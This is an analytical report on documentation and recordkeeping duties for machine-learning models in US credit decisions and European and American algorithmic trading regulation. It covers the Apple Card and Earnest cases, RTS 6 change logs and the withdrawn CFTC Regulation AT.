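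Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to tell applicants how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

For consumer loans, the lender must keep the application, the information it used to evaluate the application, the notice and the reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. If a computer makes the decision using only the items entered into it, the lender may keep just those items. The rule covers the baker's income and debts, but probably not the 412,000 older loans used to train the bank's model, since the bank used them to build the model, not to evaluate the baker. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the act, so the lender may have lawfully deleted the evidence by the time they do.

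Regulation B comes closest to addressing training in its rules on age. A lender may give points for age only if it developed its scoring system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, used accepted statistical methods and revalidates the system periodically. Even then, it can't count old age against anyone. A lender therefore needs some record of how it developed the system to show that it meets these conditions, but only if it uses age.

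### Finding a reason without a training record

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons in a points-based system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen average. Suppose our bank used a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 200 points, and the baker scored 150.

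| Factor | Baker's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts compared with income | 38 | 55 | 17 | 57 | 19 |
| Payment history | 62 | 60 | none | 66 | 4 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 28 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 42 | 12 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | | 231 | |

If the bank gives two reasons, they would be credit history and debts under the first method, and time in the job and credit history under the second. The baker might pay off a loan after the first notice but not after the second. Both notices would comply, so a useful record would include the method used.

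Neither calculation requires knowing how the bank chose the points. Analysts can do something similar with the loan-default model's 600 trees by replacing the baker's debts with a typical applicant's, running the saved model again and seeing how much the forecast falls. They need the saved model and some applications for comparison, but not the training data, the rejected alternatives or the reasons for excluding any loans.

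So a refusal notice can be accurate even if the model behind it is unsound. For example, length of credit history might earn too many points because the developers left people who recovered after a payment holiday out of the training data. The notice would correctly name credit history as the reason, and the baker couldn't tell from it that the points were wrong, though a validator with the training record might notice.

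Europeans have a somewhat stronger right to an explanation, but it doesn't depend on training records either. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result.

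### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a tech entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent had been unable to explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions for the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

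The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman and Apple, and interviewed witnesses and people who had complained. It also obtained underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints.

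The department looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a characteristic such as sex in a decision. Disparate impact means applying a policy that appears neutral but leads to unequal outcomes for a protected group. To test for disparate impact, the department used regression to estimate whether sex still made a difference among applicants with similar credit characteristics. It found that women and men with equivalent characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of either kind of discrimination.

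At the department's request, Goldman also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department. In every case Goldman could identify the factors, such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments, and the decisions appeared consistent with its policy. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

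Because Goldman had kept ordinary records of its decisions, including the data on each application, the regulator could test the complaint on hundreds of thousands of people rather than two couples. The records were of little use to customers until the regulator intervened, because most of the public anger concerned low limits and the law requires reasons only for refusals.

The inquiry was weaker as a check on the model's development. The thousands of pages may have included development files, but the published findings are based on Goldman's policies, its fair-lending program and its decisions. The department published no estimates from the regression, so outsiders can't tell how small a gap it could have detected. It also did not explain how it determined applicants' sex. A comparison of people with similar credit histories can't reveal discrimination that shaped those histories. The department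 acknowledged this wider problem and warned that lenders who build and test models on past lending data can unintentionally perpetuate old biases.

The report briefly describes one rejected alternative. For a few months, Goldman let some applicants with little or no credit history add their record of Apple purchases to their application. It stopped after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. The department found no violation in the program. In October 2024 federal regulators took separate action against Apple and Goldman for about $89 million, but Michigan Public (2024) reports that this case concerned customer service and marketing, not credit decisions.

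### The Earnest settlement

Goldman could explain its decisions when a regulator asked, but the allegations against Earnest, a student lender, suggest that Earnest often could not. Earnest denies the allegations, which it settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million in July 2025.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest staff who refused an application had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu sometimes lacked factors that the models used, such as the applicant's type of degree, so employees picked another reason. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model produced no reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had rejected the applicant, without any insight into how the underwriting model worked. A lender that kept the resulting notices to applicants for 25 months would have met the retention rule even though some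 of the recorded reasons were wrong.

The allegations about how Earnest developed its models are more serious. Its early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose variables and weights people chose by judgment. Until September 2017, one of the variables was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than white applicants, and that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

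Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions. A model trained this way learns whom the company used to approve rather than who repays. It could reproduce the effect of the college default rate without using that variable, for instance through other facts about an applicant's education. A refusal notice or a list of the model's inputs wouldn't show that the model was trained to replicate past decisions, but a training record that named the target would.

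Underwriters could also overrule the models until 2018, and Earnest allegedly had no practice for recording why. The Attorney General relied partly on internal messages in which staff discussed their uncertainty and biases. Such messages are a poor substitute for a log of overrides, both for an investigator and for a company defending its decisions.

The settlement adds several documentation duties to the yearly inventory and the four-year retention of decisions:

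- Earnest must hold its internal units accountable for documenting all decision-making when they develop new models.
- It must test its models for fair lending every year and define events that lead to extra tests. An updated model is one of the suggested events. The required records include the test methods and analyses as well as the results.
- For each rule that automatically refuses applicants, it must list the features, the thresholds, the dates of use and the test results. One such rule, in force until June 2023, had excluded everyone without US citizenship or a green card.
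- It must document the decisions that people make by judgment and keep those records for at least four years.
- It needs a way to check the accuracy of every reason on every refusal notice, and methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models.

This is far more specific than Regulation B and connects the refusal notice to the model's development, but it still has gaps. Earnest must list the data used to train and test each model, but the settlement doesn't clearly require it to keep a copy. The inventory needs to include parameters only for models in active use. If Earnest introduced a model just after one yearly inventory and retired it before the next, the inventory might never contain the parameters used in several months of decisions.

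Earnest has up to 330 days to review its compliance, correct any problems and report to the Attorney General. It must then report yearly for three years, and must supply underlying data on Massachusetts consumers on request. The Attorney General must keep Earnest's confidential information secret.

### Weaker federal scrutiny of unequal outcomes

Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* places the Earnest settlement in a series of state cases that followed a reduction in federal enforcement. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to make enforcing rules against disparate impact a low priority. Four days after the settlement, the OCC announced that its examiners would no longer look for disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from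 its Regulation B, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover it.

The bureau's proposal did not change lenders' duties to give reasons and keep applications. But under the bureau's reading of the law, a lender has less reason to compare its model's results across groups. The April 2026 guidance on bank models doesn't make up for this, since it sets no documentation standard and concentrates on risks to the bank. States can still bring cases under their own consumer laws, as Massachusetts did, but claims that rely on the federal act's standard become harder to win if that standard narrows.

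Lenders may have a reason not to test, because a written report of unequal outcomes could become evidence against them in a state court. Regulation B protects the results of some voluntary tests if the lender corrects the problems it finds. The protection covers tests that produce new information, such as sending trained people to pose as applicants, but not statistical analysis of a lender's existing loan files, which is usually the most informative test for a machine-learning model. Congress could extend the protection to this analysis, so that finding and fixing a problem doesn't leave a lender worse off than not testing.

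## European rules for trading algorithms

A faulty trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone has time to react, so the European rules concentrate on who may change the software and how fast the firm can stop it. The main text is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6 (RTS stands for regulatory technical standard). It has applied since January 3, 2018, and fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets. Britain kept RTS 6 in its own law after leaving the EU.

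RTS 6 is legally binding, unlike the American guidance on bank models. For breaches of the rules on algorithmic trading, each EU country must set a maximum fine of at least €5 million, or allow fines of up to 10% of a firm's yearly turnover.

The rules apply when a computer algorithm automatically determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. This definition is narrower than bank supervisors' definition of a model. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets authority, ESMA, excludes programs that only pick the exchange for an order and programs that only suggest an investment to a trader who then places the order by hand. It covers algorithms that design orders, even if a trader approves each one.

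### Before an algorithm trades

Suppose an EU firm trades shares with its own money. One of its algorithms contains a machine-learning model that estimates how many shares the market can absorb without a large price change, and the algorithm uses this estimate to set order sizes.

Before first using the algorithm or substantially updating it, the firm must have a clear method for developing and testing it. The method must cover design, performance, recordkeeping and approval. It must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off if necessary. RTS 6 doesn't explain what "recordkeeping" should include, so a firm's method might require a copy of the training data for every version or only the test reports.

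The firm must run most of these tests in an environment separate from the systems that send real orders. It may use an exchange's or software vendor's environment, but it remains responsible for the testing. It must also check that the algorithm reads the exchange's data correctly and works as intended with the system that matches buyers and sellers.

A person chosen by senior management must then authorize the algorithm. Before launch, the firm also sets limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build, and the number of exchanges it uses. Once the algorithm is trading, the firm's systems must automatically block orders that are too large or too far from the expected price. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

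Any later material change to the live trading systems needs a prior review, again by someone senior management has chosen, and a bigger change needs a deeper review. The firm must also tell the traders in charge of the algorithm, the compliance staff and the risk managers about any change in how its systems work.

Once a year, the firm assesses its algorithms and controls, and its risk managers write a validation report. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix the deficiencies it identifies. It must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. RTS 6 doesn't require the firm to send the report to its supervisor, so perhaps nobody outside the firm will read it unless the supervisor asks for it.

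RTS 6 should produce a good record of who decided what, but it is less strict than the 2011 American guidance about the independence of validators. It separates trading desks from risk and compliance staff, but it doesn't expressly forbid the same person from making and approving a change.

The rules require a named person's authorization only for algorithms "leading to order execution", which could exempt some machine-learning models. ESMA observes that some firms now use neural networks, generative AI and similar methods to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no person in between. Such a firm might authorize only the conventional algorithm and treat the AI model as research.

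The exemption makes sense for a model whose suggestions a person carries out, because the person can ignore a bad one. Extending it to a model whose signals feed another algorithm would be a strained reading. ESMA counts machine-learning strategies as algorithmic trading even if they only influence how another algorithm sets its orders, and it wants firms to consider the risks of AI signals when they set their order limits. It is safer for a firm to authorize and test the signal model too.

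### The four entries of the change log

Article 5(7) of RTS 6 requires firms to keep records of any material change to their trading software. The records must allow the firm to determine when the change was made, who made it, who approved it, and what it was. An entry for our trading firm might read:

| What the firm must be able to determine | Example |
|---|---|
| When the change was made | May 12, 2026, at 6:40 p.m. |
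| Who made it | A developer on the share-trading team, by name |
| Who approved it | The head of electronic trading, by name |
| What the change was | Order-size model retrained on trades from January to April; recent price swings added as an input |

This is more specific than either version of the American guidance on bank models, and it requires little extra work. Most software teams already use tools that record the first two items automatically, so they would mainly need to record the approval and describe the change in words an outsider can understand.

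The log doesn't have to include the reason for the change. The European Banking Authority's draft rules for capital models would require a reason, and a trading firm could add one in a sentence. After an accident, an investigator would want to know, for example, if the firm had retrained the order-size model because its orders had been too small to make money.

The article on the log in RTS 6 also sets no retention period. RTS 6 does require firms that trade at very high speed to record the details of each order immediately after sending it and to keep those records for five years. A sensible firm would keep the log at least as long, because the order records are much less useful without a record of which changes came before them.

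### From a bad order to the person who approved the change

On June 9, our firm's algorithm offers 14,000 shares of a small company in a quiet market, when it should have offered about 1,000. The price falls 6% within seconds. The firm's limit of 15,000 shares per order doesn't stop the sale because the order is below it. The supervisor wants to know who allowed this, and can trace it back through the records.

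| Record | What the supervisor learns |
|---|---|
| The exchange's order records | The firm, the exact time, and a code for the algorithm responsible |
| The firm's own list of codes | Which algorithm the code refers to, and which trader is in charge of it |
| The change log | The last material change, on May 12, and the names of the developer and the approver |
| The authorization and test reports | Which tests the firm ran before the change |
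| The training data, settings and seed | Nothing, unless the firm chose to keep them |

The first step works because European rules require exchanges to keep data on all orders for at least five years. Each order carries codes that identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the one responsible for its execution. Firms use similar codes when they report completed trades to their supervisors. RTS 6 also requires firms to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader are responsible for every order they have sent, partly so that in an emergency, staff who want to stop one faulty algorithm can tell which orders belong to it.

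The supervisor could probably get the approver's name within a day or so. Few other regimes for financial models link a single output to a named person so directly.

An investigator can't explain the mistake from the name alone and also needs the training data exactly as they were on May 12. Suppose the exchange's data feed counted some trades in small companies twice in March, so the model learned that the market could absorb far more of these shares than it could. The log correctly shows that the developer retrained the model on trades from January to April, but nobody can find the error from that description. If the firm downloads the same months again after the exchange has corrected its files, the retrained model may behave well, and the firm will be unable to reproduce the fault.

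RTS 6 requires firms to have a surveillance system that can replay their orders and trades, but it has no similar requirement for training. This is probably because the Commission adopted it in July 2016, when people still wrote the rules of most trading algorithms by hand. The code of such an algorithm explains nearly everything it does.

The algorithm codes also may not identify which version of a model sent an order. Under the EU's reporting rules, an algorithm code must be unique to each set of software code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently. Retraining the order-size model every night changes neither the software nor the strategy, so the algorithm will probably keep the same code. The code on the June 9 order would then match dozens of versions. The firm can solve this by saving each night's parameters with the date and using the time of the order to find the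 version that sent it. The files for this kind of model are small, so storing a year of them would cost very little.

### What the supervisor may demand

Article 17(2) of MiFID II lets supervisors require a firm to provide, regularly or as the need arises, a description of its trading strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and details of its tests. Supervisors can also request further information at any time about the firm's algorithmic trading and the systems it uses. The firm must keep sufficient records for supervisors to check its compliance.

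The article doesn't mention source code, which an American regulator once proposed to open to inspection, but "further information" is broad enough that a supervisor could probably ask for the training data as well. However, the firm may have lawfully deleted the data, since it has no express duty to keep them. A duty to keep a snapshot of the data for each version would help here, but giving supervisors more power to demand files would not.

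Supervisors also need staff who can understand the files. In 2015, ESMA reviewed how national regulators applied its earlier guidelines on automated trading. It found that most had built the guidelines into their work but needed more IT expertise and enough resources for proper supervision, according to Mondaq's *European Securities and Markets Authority publishes report on implementation of automated trading*. Regulators have had more than a decade to hire since that review, which predates RTS 6, but the algorithms have also become harder to understand, so it is unclear whether supervisors are any closer to keeping up.

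### ESMA on retraining and artificial intelligence

ESMA issued its briefing on February 26, 2026. In its announcement, ESMA (2026) described it as a non-binding tool for areas where national supervisors had taken different approaches, including testing and outsourcing. Supervisors don't have to give reasons if they don't follow it.

The briefing is most useful on the question RTS 6 leaves open, namely what counts as a material change. ESMA defines it as any modification that may alter the behavior, risk profile or "compliance posture" of an algorithm, system or strategy, and treats "substantial update" as the same thing. Firms must time-stamp, approve and record all such changes. ESMA also lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting:

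- new rules for setting price, timing or quantity
- different types of orders, or a different way of splitting them up
- use in new securities or markets
- new thresholds for risk controls or for switching the algorithm off
- a new vendor or data feed
- retraining or modifying a machine-learning component

Under the last item, a firm can't treat retraining as routine maintenance without thinking about it. But "consider" is a weak word, and it is hard to reconcile with the definition. Almost any retraining may alter an algorithm's behavior a little, so a literal reading of the definition would make every nightly update material, and our firm would need to test and approve about 250 versions a year.

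ESMA evidently doesn't expect this, because it also warns twice that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. That warning would make no sense if each recalibration were already material, so some updates must be too small to count. But ESMA gives no threshold, unlike the capital rules, which set a 15% limit. A single number would be hard to choose for algorithms that do such different things, but ESMA could have asked each firm to set and record its own thresholds.

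ESMA notes that the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed every year, currently leaves out algorithmic trading. A new credit-scoring system will therefore need a file on its training data, but the act won't require one for a share-trading system, even one that trades millions of euros an hour. The difference is understandable, since the act mainly addresses harm to people's safety and rights, and a refused borrower is easier to identify than the victims of a disorderly market. The omission leaves RTS 6 as the main source of record-keeping duties for AI in trading.

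Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA relies on two existing duties. Firms must produce a yearly validation report, and supervisors should assess how the firm takes AI into account in it. Firms must also ensure that compliance staff have a general understanding of how the algorithms work. ESMA concludes from the second duty that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This is a lot to derive from a rule about staff knowledge, because a compliance officer can understand in general terms that a neural network estimates how much the market can absorb without being able to explain why it chose 14,000 shares on June 9.

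A firm that uses a vendor's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. ESMA wants the contract to let the firm review data, test documents and records, and wants the firm to be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. American banks that rent a language model seldom have such rights. A trading firm may have more bargaining power, because a vendor that refuses these terms may be unable to sell to any regulated firm in the EU.

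Firms have disagreed about what counts as one strategy. ESMA found that some might lump many markets together while others claim to have thousands of strategies, and both practices make it harder to trace bad conduct to its source. If our firm used one strategy name for all its share trading, the supervisor who investigated the June 9 order would learn very little from the name. In the briefing, ESMA tries to fix this by defining a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective and results in observable trading behavior. It also wants each strategy to be distinguishable and testable.

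### Nightly changes of half a percent

ESMA doesn't explain how a firm should detect small changes that add up. Suppose a firm refits its order-size model every night on the latest trades. The model's own orders are part of the trading volume it learns from, so larger orders make the market look busier, which leads to still larger orders. Each refit raises the typical order by 0.5%, which is below the 10% change at which the firm's policy is to retest the algorithm.

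After *n* refits, the order size is 1.005^n times the size in the validated version. Starting from 5,000 shares, it grows like this.

| Refits since validation | Typical order | Change since the previous night | Change since the validated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,025 shares | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5,256 shares | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 19 | 5,497 shares | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 5,524 shares | 0.5% | 10.5% |
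| 60 | 6,744 shares | 0.5% | 34.9% |
| 250 | about 17,400 shares | 0.5% | 248% |

If the firm compares each version with the one before, no change reaches the 10% threshold. The firm could go a full trading year without a retest, and by then its orders would be about three and a half times as large as those it had tested. The firm might discover this in its yearly validation, but only after months of trading with an untested algorithm.

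The firm can solve this by comparing each new version with the last one it validated, as with the self-updating capital model. The test then triggers at the 20th refit, after four weeks. The firm keeps using the 19th version until it has tested and approved the 20th, which then becomes the new reference. If the drift continues, the firm will have to validate the model about 12 times a year rather than 250.

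The capital model took more than seven months to reach its limit, so a quarterly check would have caught it in time. The trading algorithm needs an automatic check every night, before the new version goes live.

The firm should run both versions on the same saved market data. If it compared its real orders in May with those in January, it couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the market had become busier. It should also check different market conditions separately, since an average can hide a dangerous change in one of them. Suppose a new version places orders that are 5% smaller on ordinary days and 40% larger when prices are falling fast. If one in 50 of the saved situations is a fast fall, the average order shrinks by about 4%, and the new version would pass a test based on the average.

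A fixed limit on order size is a second safeguard. With the limit at 15,000 shares, the firm's systems would begin to block typical orders only after about 220 refits. ESMA expects firms to recalibrate their limits periodically and considers it good practice to update them during the day as markets change. But if our firm set the limit at three times the average order of the past month, the limit would rise with the orders and never block them. The firm should therefore base its limits on what the market and its own capital can absorb, rather than on the algorithm's recent orders.

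Even with a good cumulative test, validators could accept a 10.5% increase in order size twelve times in a row, and orders would more than triple. Validators should therefore also see a chart that goes back to the first approved version. Holding versions back can also be risky, because while the firm tests the 20th version, it trades with parameters that are going out of date. If the market has just changed, that could be riskier than a slightly larger order. So the firm needs a quick test for ordinary drift, and should be willing to switch the algorithm off when it can't trust either version.

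### How well firms comply

In 2024, following a flash crash in Nordic markets two years earlier, ESMA and the national supervisors checked the limits that firms place on orders. ESMA reports, without giving figures, that most firms had built such limits into their trading and risk management, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The exercise covered order limits rather than change logs, so it is poor evidence on records.

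For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), staff at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) read the yearly self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents of ten firms that trade with their own money. They then requested data and met the firms to discuss specific areas.

The FCA found that most of the firms had complete inventories of their algorithms, and many of these described what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it and where it traded. Some inventories didn't name the people approved to operate each algorithm, which would prevent an order from being traced to a person. Most firms had a clear, written definition of a material change, but some had none, and some boards received no information about new deployments.

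Some firms checked for material changes that staff had failed to classify as material. This is good practice that few rules require, but it wouldn't catch the nightly drift unless reviewers compared versions weeks apart. Some firms went further and had a senior manager approve every change, however small. That works for a firm that makes a few changes a week, but a manager who must approve automatic updates every night will soon stop reading them.

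The weakest records concerned tests and vendors. Some firms tested their algorithms without a written policy, and poorly defined procedures for testing against an exchange's systems sometimes led to poor recordkeeping. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some didn't understand well how the vendor had developed the algorithm. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing.

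The FCA found in 2018 that firms needed to improve their documentation of development and testing. In 2025 it thought that firms' self-assessments had improved and that they understood the rules better, but some still documented development and testing inadequately. A binding duty with possible fines has therefore not been enough to produce good records at every firm, even among specialists whose whole business depends on algorithms.

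Ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA writes of "some" and "many" firms without giving numbers, so readers can't tell whether a problem occurred at two firms or five. The FCA gave each firm private feedback and, where appropriate, used attestations, in which a firm formally states that it has done or will do what the supervisor wants, but outsiders can't check whether the firms complied.

In its *Market Structure Update* (2025), the law firm Ashurst thinks many people found most of the review reasonable, but it doubts two points. The FCA had praised firms that hired external auditors to review their self-assessments. Ashurst replies that the rules don't necessarily require this, and that the most sophisticated traders struggle to find auditors who know as much as they do. It also calls compliance staff's duty to understand algorithms "tortuous", and argues that a broker with simple algorithms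 from a reputable vendor needs less knowledge than a firm that builds its own.

The second point is fair for simple algorithms, but a broker's dependence on a vendor is also a reason to ask for better documents. Auditors can check the records without understanding the trading strategy. The FCA or an auditor could pick 100 past orders at random and ask the firm for the algorithm version behind each one, the last material change before it, the approver and the test report. The share of orders with a complete answer would measure recordkeeping better than any self-assessment, and the FCA could publish it without naming firms.

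### Britain's reforms of neighboring rules

Britain is replacing much of the financial law it inherited from the EU with rules that the FCA can amend itself, but RTS 6 does not seem to be a priority. The FCA's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), a May list of planned reforms, has many entries on wholesale markets but none for RTS 6. In July the FCA proposed moving RTS 7, on exchanges' own systems, into its Handbook and revoking RTS 8, on market makers, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

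A different reform could affect the algorithm codes. Firms send the FCA a transaction report after each trade. Wiles reports that an FCA consultation proposed replacing the technical standards on these reports and on order records with Handbook rules. The final rules in the FCA's *PS26/15* (2026) cut the report from 65 fields to 52, starting on April 3, 2028. The FCA expects firms to save more than £100 million a year. Its summary doesn't name the dropped fields. If these include the fields that identify algorithms, the FCA would have to ask exchanges or the firm which algorithm was involved each time it investigated a trade.

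The FCA is also shortening the default period for which firms must correct faulty reports, from five years to three. This will save a lot of work on old reports that nobody is likely to need. But if a firm discovers it has used the wrong algorithm code for four years, the first year's reports will normally go uncorrected.

If the FCA later moves RTS 6 into its Handbook as well, it could, with little extra work, add an exact identifier for the model version and the location of its stored training data to the change log. For an algorithm that refits itself every night, firms could record both automatically and save the full data only when the cumulative test triggers. An investigator could then identify the version behind every order and get the training data for every version that a person had to approve.

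## Two US proposals that were abandoned

American regulators have twice proposed requiring detailed records for algorithms, then abandoned the proposals. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees the futures markets, wanted trading firms to preserve their source code and show it to the government on request. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers and investment advisers, wanted those firms to test and document software that influences investors. Few critics objected to keeping records, but far more objected to handing them over or thought the rules covered too many firms or kinds of software.

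### A source-code repository open to inspection

By 2014 more than 95% of trading on American futures exchanges was electronic, and over 60% of it involved an automated system on at least one side. Some rules still dated from the trading pits, where traders had to record certain orders in non-erasable ink. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), or Regulation AT, was an attempt to bring the rules up to date.

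Under Regulation AT, a firm would have needed written procedures for building and testing its algorithms. It would have had to develop software away from its live systems, test every change in-house and at each exchange where the algorithm would trade, rerun the algorithm on past market data, and check how it performed in unusual conditions. It would also have had to document its software's strategy and design. The CFTC believed most firms already did these things.

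The controversial part was a "source code repository" that would hold copies of all the code used in live trading, with an audit trail of who made each material change, when, and why. The European change log is similar, but it requires the approver's name instead of the reason for the change.

The CFTC wanted firms to keep the repository under its general rule on books and records. That rule gives any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department access to the records and requires firms to produce them promptly, according to an article on LexBlog. DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015) reports that the government at the time needed a subpoena, a formal legal demand, to get source code. WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) adds that firms could often negotiate the conditions for releasing the code.

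Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, said he knew of no other industry where the government had "such easy access to a firm's intellectual property". He and the other commissioners nevertheless voted to publish the proposal for comment.

### What firms were willing to keep

The CFTC received 54 letters, held a public discussion in June 2016 and then received 19 more. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised proposal with the same title, summarizes the comments, which show surprisingly little resistance to keeping code. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, disliked the word "repository" but supported a duty to preserve source code, its earlier versions and a record of material changes. The Alternative Investment Management Association, another hedge fund group, supported internal repositories. Both groups wanted the government to need a subpoena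 to obtain the code.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the code provisions the "most important and effective" part of the proposal. It argued that without the code, investigators would have to work out what a manipulative algorithm was doing from market data alone.

A trading firm has better reasons than a bank to keep its files secret. A rival that obtained our bank's loan-default model would learn how the bank scores applicants and might win some customers, but one that obtained a trading algorithm could predict its orders and trade ahead of them, which might make the algorithm worthless within days. Many firms feared that hackers would steal their code from government servers. The CFTC replied that it had never meant to collect the code centrally or look at it routinely.

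Other critics doubted that the CFTC's staff could understand the code, or that code alone would explain a bad trade. At the public discussion, trading firms said they would look first at the log files, which can show what an algorithm did and what triggered it. The limits of code are a good reason to keep other records as well, rather than to keep none.

Before the CFTC wrote its proposal, firms had also warned that testing rules could backfire. KCG, the successor to a trading firm that lost more than $460 million through a software error in 2012, thought that making testing too burdensome would discourage firms from improving their systems. Another commenter expected firms to take a narrow view of what counts as a change.

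### The 2016 revision

In November 2016 the CFTC tried to meet these objections.

| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision | After the 2020 withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | About 420 by the CFTC's estimate; thousands, according to some critics | About 120, selected by trading volume | None |
| Source code | Copies of all code used in live trading | Code, settings and parameters, for five years | No specific duty |
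| Record of changes | Who, when and for what purpose | Only if the firm produces one anyway | No specific duty |
| Log files | No specific duty | Only if the firm produces them anyway | No specific duty |
| Access to the code | Any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department | A subpoena or a "special call", each approved by the commissioners | A subpoena |

The revision was better on parameters and log files but worse on the change log. It would have required a firm to keep records of its changes for five years only if the firm already tracked them. The duty would therefore have missed the careless firms, whose changes an investigator would find hardest to reconstruct.

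Suppose the firm with the order-size model had traded futures in Chicago rather than shares in Europe. After the firm's oversized order on June 9, the CFTC could have obtained the code, the parameters in use that day and any logs. But the CFTC's definition of source code didn't mention training data, so the firm could still have deleted the faulty March data that caused the mistake.

The revision was hardest on firms that used vendors' software. The vendor would have to certify that it met the standards, and again after every material change, and the trading firm would have to check that the certification was accurate. If the CFTC asked for the vendor's code, the trading firm would be responsible for producing it. Trading Technologies, a large vendor, had already said that it didn't show customers its code, so a firm could have broken the rule because its vendor refused to cooperate.

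### The dispute over subpoenas

Commissioner Giancarlo usually voted to publish proposals even when they needed work, but he voted against this one. He pointed out in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) that the CFTC could already get source code with a subpoena, so the dispute was about whether the owner had any say. The owner can challenge a subpoena's scope and timing, or claim that the law protects some of the material, but would have no such chance with a special call. The rule would also not stop the market oversight staff from passing the code to the enforcement staff, who would then not need a subpoena.

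The CFTC proposed the special call because subpoenas are usually used in enforcement investigations, and its oversight staff might want to understand a market disruption without suspecting anybody of breaking the law. This is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why the owner should lose the right to object. The special call wouldn't have been faster either, since both procedures needed a vote of the commissioners, as Giancarlo noted. The CFTC could have kept the special call and let owners contest it.

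On security, the CFTC cited existing laws under which an official who discloses trade secrets can go to prison. Such laws deter deliberate leaks, but Giancarlo was at least as worried about theft and carelessness. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from a federal agency. A former OCC employee had copied thousands of the agency's files onto two thumb drives and couldn't find them again. An attack had also crashed the CFTC's own servers, on the day firms learned that the agency was going ahead with the revision. (It was a denial-of-service attack, which blocks access to servers but doesn't in itself steal anything.)

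Giancarlo wanted the rule to include specific protections, such as a promise that the CFTC would read code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and would return it afterwards. The CFTC had described similar precautions, but only as options for its staff. The two sides were fairly close, and a paragraph in the rule might have settled most of this disagreement.

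Giancarlo also feared the precedent. The US government had opposed Chinese demands for American companies' source code, and would find opposing such demands harder if its own regulators made similar ones. He expected other American agencies to ask next for the code used in phones, search engines and driverless cars. The point about China is stronger, because those agencies would still need their own legal authority.

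### The withdrawal of Regulation AT

Regulation AT did not advance after Giancarlo became the CFTC's acting chair in January 2017. In June 2020, under the next chair, Heath Tarbert, the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw it. In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority rejected registering firms based on how they trade, access to source code without a subpoena, and detailed requirements for risk controls. It did not specifically criticize preserving code or logging changes.

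The demand for access did the most political damage. It turned Giancarlo from a skeptical supporter into an opponent, and in 2020 another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, still called it "likely unconstitutional", though no court ever ruled on it. The majority could have removed this problem by deleting the special call, relying on subpoenas and adopting only the duty to preserve code, which the hedge funds' own associations had accepted. But it dropped the whole package because it also opposed registering more firms and the fixed list of controls. Tarbert argued that the list would have frozen controls as they were in 2015, while trading volumes had since grown by more than half.

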